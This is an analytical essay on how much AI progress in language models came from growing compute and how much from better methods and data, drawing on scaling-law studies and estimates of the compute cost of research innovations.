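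"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested GPT-3 models of different sizes in three ways: with an instruction alone, with an instruction and one worked example, and with as many examples as would fit in the input, typically 10 to 100. The parameters stayed fixed, so each model had to learn the task from its input. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, scores rose steadily with model size, and they rose faster when the input included examples. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, GPT-2 had scored 55, while GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85 with several. On the trivia test TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with several, which beat systems trained specifically for that test.

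GPT-3 still struggled with some reading-comprehension tests and with judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its training text was both larger and more varied than GPT-2's, so size was not the only change. Still, comparing the two models is about as close to a clean test of the effect of resources as the field has, because the research direction stayed the same while the number of parameters grew more than a hundredfold. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that experts at a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that the model's abilities came merely from more parameters and data.

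### The scaling hypothesis

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen recalls a consensus that GPT-3 was a disappointing paper and a colossal waste. Branwen had been one of the few to take the opposite view in 2020. Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* sets out the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train ever larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Branwen attributed a weaker version to DeepMind, in which each component can scale but researchers must first invent the components one by one.

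Gwern explains why predicting text might lead to something like reasoning by describing what a network has to learn as its loss, measured in bits per character, falls. Guessing at random gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common lowers this to about 5, and learning vocabulary lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. People manage about 0.7, and closing the remaining gap requires keeping track of who is alive in a story, or knowing that ice cream in a freezer does not melt. These skills hardly affect the average loss. Always choosing the right pronoun for a person in a story, for example, lowers it by less than 0.02 bits per character. On this view, a network acquires most of its intelligence during the last small reductions in loss.

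Gwern writes in the essay that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the drop was closer to a quarter. The smaller drop makes the change in ability more striking, but it also makes the effect of any given drop harder to predict. Gwern admitted that, as far as he knew, nobody could predict what abilities the next drop would produce.

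The essay also explains why OpenAI got there first. GPT-3 cost roughly $5 million to train, which Google could easily have paid. Gwern argues that Google's labs had the hardware, budgets and people but lacked "the courage of their convictions", which money could not supply. He quotes Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, as saying that the ideas behind deep learning already existed and that, once data and compute were available, what was missing was conviction.

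This is a good argument that research focus decided the timing, but the advantage was short-lived. Gwern's evidence was that no comparable model had appeared 152 days after the GPT-3 paper, which is little time to plan and train one. The Chinchilla paper, from early 2022, lists three models with more parameters than GPT-3, each from a different developer. OpenAI also needed outside money to act on its convictions, and set up a for-profit company to raise it. Conviction is also not a reliable sign of being right, since Douglas Lenat believed in Cyc for four decades. OpenAI had better grounds for its confidence, because results from smaller models had already shown how loss fell with scale.

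### The human design inside scaled systems

Six days after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that scaling still requires human ingenuity, but in different parts of the work. His main example was convolutional networks, whose designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. A network that had to learn this would need vastly more computation. People also choose the rest of the design and the training procedure, and they label the images. In his view, encoding knowledge in millions of labels builds it in just as much as writing a rule does.

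Brooks thought the missing knowledge showed in the results. One vision system mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. No person would make that mistake, because people know stop signs are red. Machines also needed huge numbers of examples to learn what people learn from a handful, and only very large companies could afford the training. He considered it impractical to simply add computation, because chips were improving more slowly and a self-driving car's computer used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain.

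Later results counter several of these points. GPT-3 needed no labels because it was trained to predict the next word, which the text already supplies. It could learn a new task from a few examples, but only after training on 300 billion tokens. The Vision Transformer uses the same plain design that works for text and is competitive with the best convolutional networks, a result Gwern counts among the successes of scale. This weakens Brooks's main example, since convolution now looks like a way to save computation at a certain scale, and large enough systems can work without it.

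Sutton still wanted people to design methods of learning and searching, but he wanted them to stop programming in what they had already discovered. He and Brooks disagree mostly about how much structure people should supply. GPT-3 also depended on a human invention, the Transformer.

Brooks was right about the cost of computation. Sutton's argument relies on computation becoming cheaper for everyone, so that a patient researcher eventually has enough of it. Since then, leading labs have increased their compute largely by spending far more money, which favors the richest labs, whereas cheaper chips would benefit every lab. The same scaling law is therefore now a stronger argument that resources determine which labs lead.

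### Running out of text

A program that plays Go can generate as many training games as its computers have time to play. A model that learns from human writing is limited to the text people have written, and larger models need much more of it. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with one trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion needs about 216 trillion.

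The formula predicts that if the supply of training data stops growing, using more compute to train larger models would bring almost no improvement. With 1.4 trillion tokens, the amount used for Chinchilla, the data term in the published fit is about 0.16 however large the model becomes. Even an infinitely large network would lower the predicted loss only from 1.94 to 1.85.

But the limit applies to new text of a given quality, and labs can change both the quality and the source. Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that a model of a given size needs fewer tokens when the data is better. Labs can also use compute to make new training material through synthetic text and reinforcement learning, much as Go programs do through self-play. So far, scarcity of text has not halted progress in pretraining. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*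 that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

### Lower loss and general ability

A more basic objection is that loss measures prediction, while people want general ability. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a post written after GPT-3, accepted that loss would keep falling but wrongly predicted that the resulting models would not be "smart" in any way GPT-3 was not. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76 on the company's own test data, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4, as summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

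However, loss and ability are only loosely linked. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher but did worse in four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It has an infinite loss on ordinary text, yet it could be extremely capable.

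In the same post, from November 2026, Ivanov estimated how much progress occurs without lower pretraining loss. He used each base model's loss and the release date to fit the scores of 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released over 18 months, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models overall improved by 13.3. About half of the pace (52%, range 35% to 75%) was therefore independent of better text prediction, and most of that probably came from post-training. Nineteen models are a small sample, and closed models may behave differently. The result also doesn't separate the effect of ideas from that of compute, because labs have been spending more compute on post-training as well as improving its methods.

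### Advice on choosing a problem

In "The Bitter Lesson," Sutton advises researchers to work on methods that continue to improve as computation grows, and he names two, search and learning. This is advice about research direction, though people on both sides tend to read the essay as a claim that compute matters and ideas do not.

The right research direction depends partly on the resources its supporters expect to have, as an invented example shows. Suppose that at a lab's present level of compute, a method full of expert knowledge has a reducible loss of 1.0 and a general method has 1.5. If compute grows by a factor of C, the first loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05 and the second to C^−0.15. The expert method stays ahead until compute has grown about 58-fold. With a thousand times the compute, its loss is 0.71 and the general method's is 0.53. A researcher with one computer and a three-year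 grant should therefore choose the expert method, while a lab that expects a thousandfold increase should choose the general one.

To pass Sutton's test, a method must perform better on the problem that matters when it is given more computation. Using a lot of computation is not enough. The Fifth Generation machines drew logical conclusions very quickly, but only from facts and rules that people had written. A faster machine could reach more conclusions from the same rules without learning anything new about the world. Researchers can check whether a method scales by doing a series of small runs before paying for a large one.

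Several research directions may benefit from more compute. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scaling keeps outperforming other approaches but asks on which problems. Self-play in games and text prediction both improve with compute, and Sutton's essay gives no way to choose between them as a route to general AI. Sutton has since become a critic of language models.

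## How much progress came from compute and how much from better methods

A scaling law describes how extra compute affects performance when the method stays the same. But the language models of 2023 differed from those of 2012 in design, and had better training text and better training procedures, as well as vastly more compute. To separate the contributions of compute and methods, researchers measure each improvement in method by how much compute it saves.

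### Measuring a method in units of compute

Suppose an old method needs 10^22 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs only 10^21. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) writes this gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) operations to match the performance of the old method trained with C operations. If f is constant, the improvement is scale-independent and gives a student the same gain as a large lab. If f grows with C, the improvement is scale-dependent, and the gain might be 5 for the student and 1,000 for the lab.

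Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over an agreed older method. A lab that trains a model on 10^24 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as the older one has used 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. Because the two factors multiply, researchers usually split the growth in effective compute between them by counting doublings, as in the toy model, and call each factor's share of the doublings its share of the "log gain".

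Researchers often call the efficiency part "algorithmic progress", but it includes anything that lowers the compute needed, such as cleaner training text. It also leaves out some improvements. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mentions learning from human feedback, image handling and tool use as important changes that don't really amount to "efficiency".

### The 22,000-fold estimate

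Most of this debate starts from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who collected the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia articles and an older standard collection of text. They fitted a scaling law in which every parameter and every token becomes more valuable each year:

L = A/(N·e^(aY))^α + B/(D·e^(bY))^β

Y is the number of years since a reference date, and *a* and *b* are the yearly growth rates of efficiency. The other letters mean the same as in the DeepMind formula. This formula leaves out the irreducible loss E, which could not be estimated precisely from the data. If newer models match older ones that were twice their size, the fitted value of *a* is higher.

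Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months. Extended over 2014 to 2023, their estimates imply that better methods had the same effect as increasing compute about 22,000-fold. Compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. These gains equal 14.4 doublings from methods and 19.9 from compute, so compute supplied 58% of the combined gain on a log scale.

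The uncertainty is very large because small differences in a yearly rate compound. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, the slower rate gives a gain of about 190-fold and the faster one about 17 million-fold. Ho and colleagues point out that they never directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

Ho and colleagues also divided the credit a second way, using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that introduces the factors in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. In the toy model, Lab A's ideas rose from 1 to 8 and its compute from 1 to 4. Ideas add 7 points if they come first and 28 if they come second, so their Shapley value is the average, 17.5 of the 31 points gained. By this method, they attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models to larger models and more data, and 5%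 to 40% to better methods.

The share of progress that came from scaling depends on the starting point. Scaling accounts for 81% of the improvement from a simple 2012 network to GPT-3, and 93% of the improvement from an early 2018 Transformer to GPT-3. The second figure is higher because that comparison leaves out the Transformer's invention.

### Labs of unequal quality

The formula assumes that all labs are equally efficient in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this would rule out Anthropic having better methods than xAI, or xAI having better methods than a university. The assumption matters because labs choose how much text and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are.

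If the labs with the best methods also use the most text, the fit will underestimate progress in methods, because some of the benefit of those methods will be attributed to text. If good methods allow labs to use less text, the fit will overestimate progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true improvement of 45% a year. The fit gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between text and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

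A comparison with controlled experiments suggests the second case. When one team varies the amount of text and keeps its method fixed, as in the data behind the Chinchilla formula, the exponent β is about 0.37. Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. They divide by β to calculate the yearly rate of progress, so a β nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Dividing the growth rate behind the 22,000-fold gain by nine would reduce the gain to about threefold.

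The full correction is almost certainly too large, because in direct experiments the Transformer alone improves on the older design by much more than a factor of three. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate, and Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponent to the scale of the models in their data. The objection still applies to almost any estimate based on published models, because nobody assigns methods and budgets to labs at random.

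### Testing the improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own models. They first ran ablations, in which they changed one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The components included how the model represents word order and the procedure that adjusts its parameters. Most of the newer versions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

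The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains would make a modern Transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design for text before the Transformer, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Even with published estimates for better data and other changes the team did not test, the total stayed below 100-fold, hundreds of times less than 22,000.

To explain the gap, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and fitted a curve to each. These curves give the loss above an estimated minimum of 1.9:

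- LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067
- Early Transformer: 74.9 × C^−0.089

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute increases, so its advantage grows. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the team takes as the budget of a typical notable model in 2023, the Transformer's curve gives a loss of 0.81. The LSTM's curve reaches the same loss at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 1,400 times as much compute. The table repeats this calculation at smaller budgets.

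| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14 |
| 10^18 | 6.3 × 10^19 | 63 |
| 10^20 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 280 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1,400 |

With unrounded numbers, Gundlach and colleagues get a 1,309-fold gain from two scale-dependent changes. This is the product of 352 for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers sized by Kaplan's advice and 3.7 for the later switch to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and text. All the scale-independent improvements multiply the gain by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes therefore supply 88% of the log gain in this reconstruction. On this account, there were only two important inventions rather than a steady stream, and both became more valuable as compute budgets grew.

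The extrapolation is the weak point. Epoch AI notes that the scaling runs in the first version of the paper went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, and that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17. That version extended the curves to about 10^23 FLOP and estimated a total gain of over 20,000-fold, close to Ho and colleagues' figure. The later version extends them only to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, still several orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

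Small errors in the exponents can greatly change the estimated gain when the curves are extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two large changes still accounted for most of the gain. Better-tuned LSTMs might also scale better, since researchers have spent far more effort on learning to scale Transformers.

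### Progress that depends on the baseline

The yearly rate of progress is ambiguous because the benefit of some methods depends on scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical field that switches to Transformers in 2018 and afterward only makes its models larger. Measured against LSTMs, its methods would seem to improve every year, because larger models benefit more from the switch. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which a series of increasingly large Transformers improves by about 63% a year against an LSTM baseline but not at all against a plainer Transformer whose disadvantage is the same at every scale.

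Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version of the results to show how much growing compute contributed to efficiency gains. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold up to 2025 with the historical growth in compute, but would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer.

The scale-independent part may be even smaller. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only some of a network's parameters for each token, with a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain grows with compute, though they disagree about its size. One puts it at sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP, and the other at 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP.

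Estimates that include later stages of training are higher and even less certain. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which combines many tests into one scale, finds that reaching a given capability takes about six times less compute each year. In a February 2026 post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the first author of the 22,000-fold estimate, gave a best guess of ten times less a year, with an 80% interval from two to 50.

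Ho found this rate hard to reconcile with how little the designs had changed. A tenfold efficiency gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a fairly similar architecture. Ho thinks scale dependence and better data explain most of the discrepancy, but isn't sure their effects are large enough.

Progress measured on a much smaller model is slower. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, a model called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost $73 to train, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, engineering 2.5 and better data 8. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold, slightly less than a doubling each year. This is a guess about one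 comparison, but slower progress at small scale is what we would expect if the methods help more at larger scale.

### What separates the best models from the rest

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used test scores instead of loss and compared developers as well as years. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's training compute as 6ND and converted its score to log-odds, ln(score / (100% − score)), so 50% becomes 0 and 73% becomes about 1.

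They then fitted this equation:

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Using ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. At equal compute, models from the last of three periods had log-odds 0.69 higher than those from the first. Dividing 0.69 by 0.79 gives about 0.88, and 10^0.88 is about 7.5, so progress shared by the whole field was worth the same as using about 7.5 times as much compute.

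Differences between developers were larger. Small developers would have needed about 61 times more compute to match the results of the most efficient developers. Efficiency also varied among models from the same developer. After accounting for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute nevertheless explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. In their data, the best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the best of the last period was GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. GPT-4.5 used almost 5,000 times as much compute. Multiplying that by the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress gives a 37,500-fold increase in effective compute, or 15.2 doublings. The increase in compute itself accounts for 12.3 of those doublings,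 or 81%.

This sum leaves out the developer and remainder terms. OpenAI's methods add 0.3 to the log-odds compared with Meta's, but the remainder subtracts 1.3 because GPT-4.5 performed much worse for its compute than other OpenAI models. Compute alone predicts a rise of 2.9, but the actual rise was 2.5. Compute therefore "explains" over 100% of the improvement, partly because GPT-4.5's weak performance made the actual rise smaller.

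The choice of first and last model also affects the result. Llama 2 70B was the strongest model of its period only within this dataset, since OpenAI had released the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI hasn't published a compute figure for GPT-4.5, so the one used here is an outside estimate. The table shows how compute's share changes under other assumptions, with the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress held constant.

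| Assumption | Growth in compute | Compute's share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues' figures | 5,000-fold | 81% |
| GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the estimated compute | 500-fold | 76% |
| The starting model used 25 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B | 200-fold | 72% |
| Both changes | 20-fold | 60% |

Compute still accounts for more than half of the progress in every row, so the conclusion is fairly robust for this period. Mertens and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they left out every model whose compute they knew only from that outside source.

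The result may not apply to current models. The data end in March 2025, and Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When they added those models back, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it remained the largest factor. The formula 6ND also leaves out reinforcement learning, which now takes much more compute than it did then. This could bias the result in either direction. Some of the progress attributed to better methods would be due to uncounted compute, but the methods for using reinforcement learning at scale were also new.

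Developers also often train small models by distillation, on the outputs of a stronger model, and the 6ND formula doesn't count the stronger model's compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with only 3% of its training compute. Microsoft, one of the most efficient developers in the study, trained its small Phi models largely on artificial text. Part of the 61-fold "secret sauce" may therefore be compute used on other models.

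Mertens and colleagues find nearly the opposite below the frontier. Among the main developers, the compute needed for a fixed score of about 15% fell 50-fold over the period. Because the score is held constant, better methods, including distillation, must explain the fall. Matching last year's models therefore depends mainly on methods, while progress beyond the best existing model has depended mostly on compute.

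### Better data as an idea and as a purchase

None of these studies cleanly separates the effects of better learning methods from those of better text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the two separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained models on many combinations of recipe and text, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Since loss isn't comparable between different texts, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

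At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements in training text had the same effect as 12 times as much compute, and six years of improvements in training recipes had the same effect as 3.7 times as much. Together they were equivalent to about 44 times as much compute, and text accounted for about two-thirds of that gain, measured in doublings of compute. The two gains were largely independent, so the new text helped old recipes about as much as new ones. The gain from recipes looks small partly because all the recipes use Transformers.

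Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, explains in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) why the choice of training text can matter so much. A network learns common patterns before rare ones, so from unfiltered web text it will learn forum styles and celebrity gossip long before advanced mathematics, and it must be very large to learn the mathematics. A much smaller network can learn the subject if its training text is mostly mathematics. Millidge thinks this is why some tiny models now outperform the giant models of a few years ago on the skills that benchmarks test.

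The 12-fold gain may not hold for large models. Patel and Han point out that a small network has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one can absorb almost everything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which works less well than training on a larger, less filtered dataset. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, by contrast, grows with scale, so a measurement at 10^19 FLOP probably overstates how much filtering matters at the frontier and understates how much architecture does.

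Whether better data counts as an idea or a resource depends on how a lab obtains it. One recent public collection was built using a classifier trained to predict which web pages would improve a model. This method is mainly an idea, and other labs can copy it cheaply. Expert-written problems and solutions are mainly a resource that labs buy. According to Epoch AI, Surge AI, which sells such data, had more than $1 billion in revenue, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Generating artificial text takes compute, though someone must still work out what to generate.

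The public datasets that Patel and Han used improved mostly through wider collection and better filtering, so most of their 12-fold gain from data should be credited to ideas. At a frontier lab, more of that gain comes from spending. If the entire 12-fold gain were credited to resources, methods would account for only about a third of the doublings in their experiment. The same results can therefore support either side, depending on whether better data is counted as a method or a resource.

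### What would have happened without the idea

Compute's share of past progress doesn't show how much progress the field would have made without new ideas. If compute supplied 81% of the log gain, the field would have made 81% of the progress without new ideas only if the growth in compute had been possible and useful without them.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows with an extreme example how far the two answers can differ. The usual calculation assumes that capability equals methods times compute. The alternative is

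capability = min(methods, compute) × compute

where "min" means the smaller of the two, so better methods help only a lab with enough compute to use them. Suppose methods and compute both grow from 1 to 100. Capability then grows from 1 to 10,000. Someone who makes the usual assumption will divide 10,000 by 100, conclude that methods also contributed a factor of 100, and give each half of the credit. But if compute had stayed at 1, capability would have stayed at 1 however good the methods became. If methods had stayed at 1, it would have reached only 100.

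By the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, an LSTM trained on a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would have matched an early Transformer trained on about 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP, some 230 times less. Compute for notable models was growing about 4.1-fold a year, so as a rough estimate, the field would have been set back almost four years without the Transformer.

But this assumes that labs could have trained LSTMs at that scale and would have paid for it. In *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), Millidge doubts the first part, arguing that meaningful scaling was extremely difficult before the Transformer and that the main purpose of research on model design is to remove obstacles to further scaling. An LSTM leaves much of a GPU idle, and its training signal fades as it travels back through the text. If each step keeps 90% of the signal, less than 0.003% remains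 after 100 steps, so the network can hardly learn from distant words. The Transformer uses attention to link distant words directly. It also adds each layer's output to its input instead of replacing it, which helps the signal pass through many layers.

Patel and Han likewise write that the main value of better model designs was probably to make larger amounts of compute usable, which their measurement at a fixed 10^19 FLOP can't capture. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated the Transformer's gain at 7.2-fold, but added that this could be too low if the design also made some of the growth in compute productive.

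If the team at Google had missed the Transformer, another team would probably have found something similar after a delay of unknown length. Forethought argues that scale makes such ideas easier to notice. At today's budgets, even a badly built Transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so researchers would see the advantage without careful tuning. But if LSTMs had kept scaling poorly, companies would have had less reason to buy the compute that would have made a better design stand out.

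The regression by Mertens and colleagues can't measure how much the Transformer contributed, because practically all of their 809 models are Transformers. A method that every model shares raises all the scores together, so its effect becomes part of the constant, and the regression attributes the growth that the method made possible to compute.

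## What it costs to find a new method

The Transformer made years of spending on more compute worthwhile, yet training the larger model its inventors built would now cost about fifty dollars. If new methods are usually that cheap to find, a bigger budget does little to produce them. But the fifty dollars excludes failed attempts and later tests, and if those usually make the total far higher, a lab's methods depend partly on its budget.

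### From idea to adopted method

Researchers first test ideas for better training on small models. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, the best runs take less than two minutes. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that each further 1% gain takes about 16 hours of skilled work, worth roughly $2,400. That labor costs far more than a single run, but timings vary by chance, so contributors must average many runs to confirm a small gain.

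Researchers then need to test the idea at larger scale, because some gains shrink as models grow while others, like the Transformer's, increase. At this stage chips become a major cost, and a few large runs account for most of it. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 3,534 training runs behind Moshi, a speech model from the lab Kyutai, and found that 13% of the runs used nearly 89% of the compute.

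Finally, the lab uses the method in a full training run. It would have trained a model anyway, so the run isn't really part of the cost of finding the method, but a bad method can spoil the run. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 1.05 million chip-hours, or $2.1 million at $2 per chip-hour, and frontier runs cost much more. METR notes that a lab may have to spend millions of dollars on training before it can accurately measure how a new pretraining method affects a frontier model.

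Developers do adopt some ideas widely, such as Muon, a procedure for adjusting a network's parameters that began as an entry in the NanoGPT speedrun.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett found the paper that introduced it and added up the compute for all the models trained in that paper. The table converts some of these totals to dollars at the rental price used earlier.

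| Innovation | Year | Compute (FLOP) | Rental cost today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | $90 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | $1,400 |
| Chinchilla scaling law | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | $230,000 |
| DeepSeek's memory-saving form of attention | 2024 | 1.56 × 10^23 | $350,000 |
| Training a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.85 × 10^23 | $860,000 |

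The last row is the most expensive innovation in the catalogue. All 36 innovations together used about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which cost about $3.3 million. Nine used almost no compute, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a whole model to check the result. Some of these nine still needed many chips at once. One, a method for splitting a model across machines, was tested on hardware equivalent to about 480 H100 chips.

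Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a strict limit on compute. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half of them, and so would a limit of eight H100 GPUs. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow research on methods dramatically.

This is good evidence that small groups could have afforded many of the experiments. But companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations, and universities only seven. Companies had advantages besides chips, such as staff who worked on large language models every day. Nine of the innovations concern training on many chips at once, a problem that a group without a large cluster rarely faces.

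The compute needed to develop a new method is also rising. Excluding innovations that used almost none, compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost in dollars roughly doubled annually. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, or about $2.2 million.

Rising use of compute doesn't prove that new ideas need more of it. Researchers with more chips tend to run bigger experiments. Developers also tend to cite their own work. Five of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek, and four of those used at least 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which makes the recent innovations in the catalogue look more compute-intensive. The training compute of notable models grew even faster, about 4.1-fold a year, so the compute used to develop an innovation has probably fallen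 relative to the compute used to train a large model.

### What the catalogue leaves out

Papers mostly report experiments that worked, so Barnett's figures understate what researchers spent. In the Moshi logs, design and tuning took 71% of the compute, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, safety analyses and ablations another 11%, and the final models less than 4%. The Moshi paper mainly reports the ablations and the final models, which together used about 15%. If Barnett's papers had the same ratio, the true cost of the 36 innovations would be about seven times higher, or $22 million. One speech project is a weak basis for that correction, but it suggests the size of the error.

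The catalogue also leaves out much of the later testing at scale, which makes its figures too low. Training Chinchilla, for example, took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND formula, more than five times Barnett's entry for the Chinchilla scaling law. Barnett also does not count the earlier research that each innovation built on, such as the work on attention in Montreal that preceded the Transformer.

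Outsiders can't check how much closed labs spend developing the methods they don't publish. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often work at the largest scales, so their unpublished methods may well have cost more to develop.

One bias works in the opposite direction and tends to make Barnett's figures overstate the compute needed to find the innovations. The researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. With less, they would have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner. The figures are therefore a lower bound only on the compute the researchers actually used.

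### Experiments in a lab's budget

A lab's accounts include the cost of its failed attempts. In the figures that Denain and Wu collected for 2024 and 2025, final training runs made up less than a quarter of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). MiniMax had the highest share, but it falls to about 12%, close to the other two, when the final runs for its Hailuo video models are excluded. This slightly understates the share, because the research behind those runs is still counted.

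Budgets have grown a great deal since then. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 amount, though this includes the cost of answering users' queries.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that development of Olmo 3, meaning experiments, tuning and failed runs, took 82.2% of the chip-hours, not counting the generation of artificial data. The share was about 50% for the same group's earlier models, which involved mainly pretraining. It rose mainly because modern models go through more stages, each with its own choices to test. Development took 68.5% of the compute for pretraining, more than 91% for every stage of post-training, and 97.5% for mid-training, in which developers continue training on carefully selected text.

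New approaches also take more compute to develop. Moshi contains a fairly standard language model, and the total compute used to develop it was about 6.5 times that of its final training run. For Moshi's main speech model, which took a new approach, the total was about 40 times that of the final run. A lab that leaves the usual research direction may therefore have to run many more experiments for each finished model.

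These budgets are much larger than the costs in Barnett's catalogue. Even after the sevenfold correction, all 36 innovations cost less than half a percent of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Part of the difference went to artificial data and unreleased models. Much of the rest probably went to testing hundreds of candidate ideas to find out which still work at large scale and in combination, since the gains from different methods overlap.

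### Two formulas for research

Whether money can buy ideas also depends on how well one input can replace another. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. Here the inputs are labour L and experiment compute C, and the output is progress in methods. The simplest common choice is the Cobb-Douglas form:

progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

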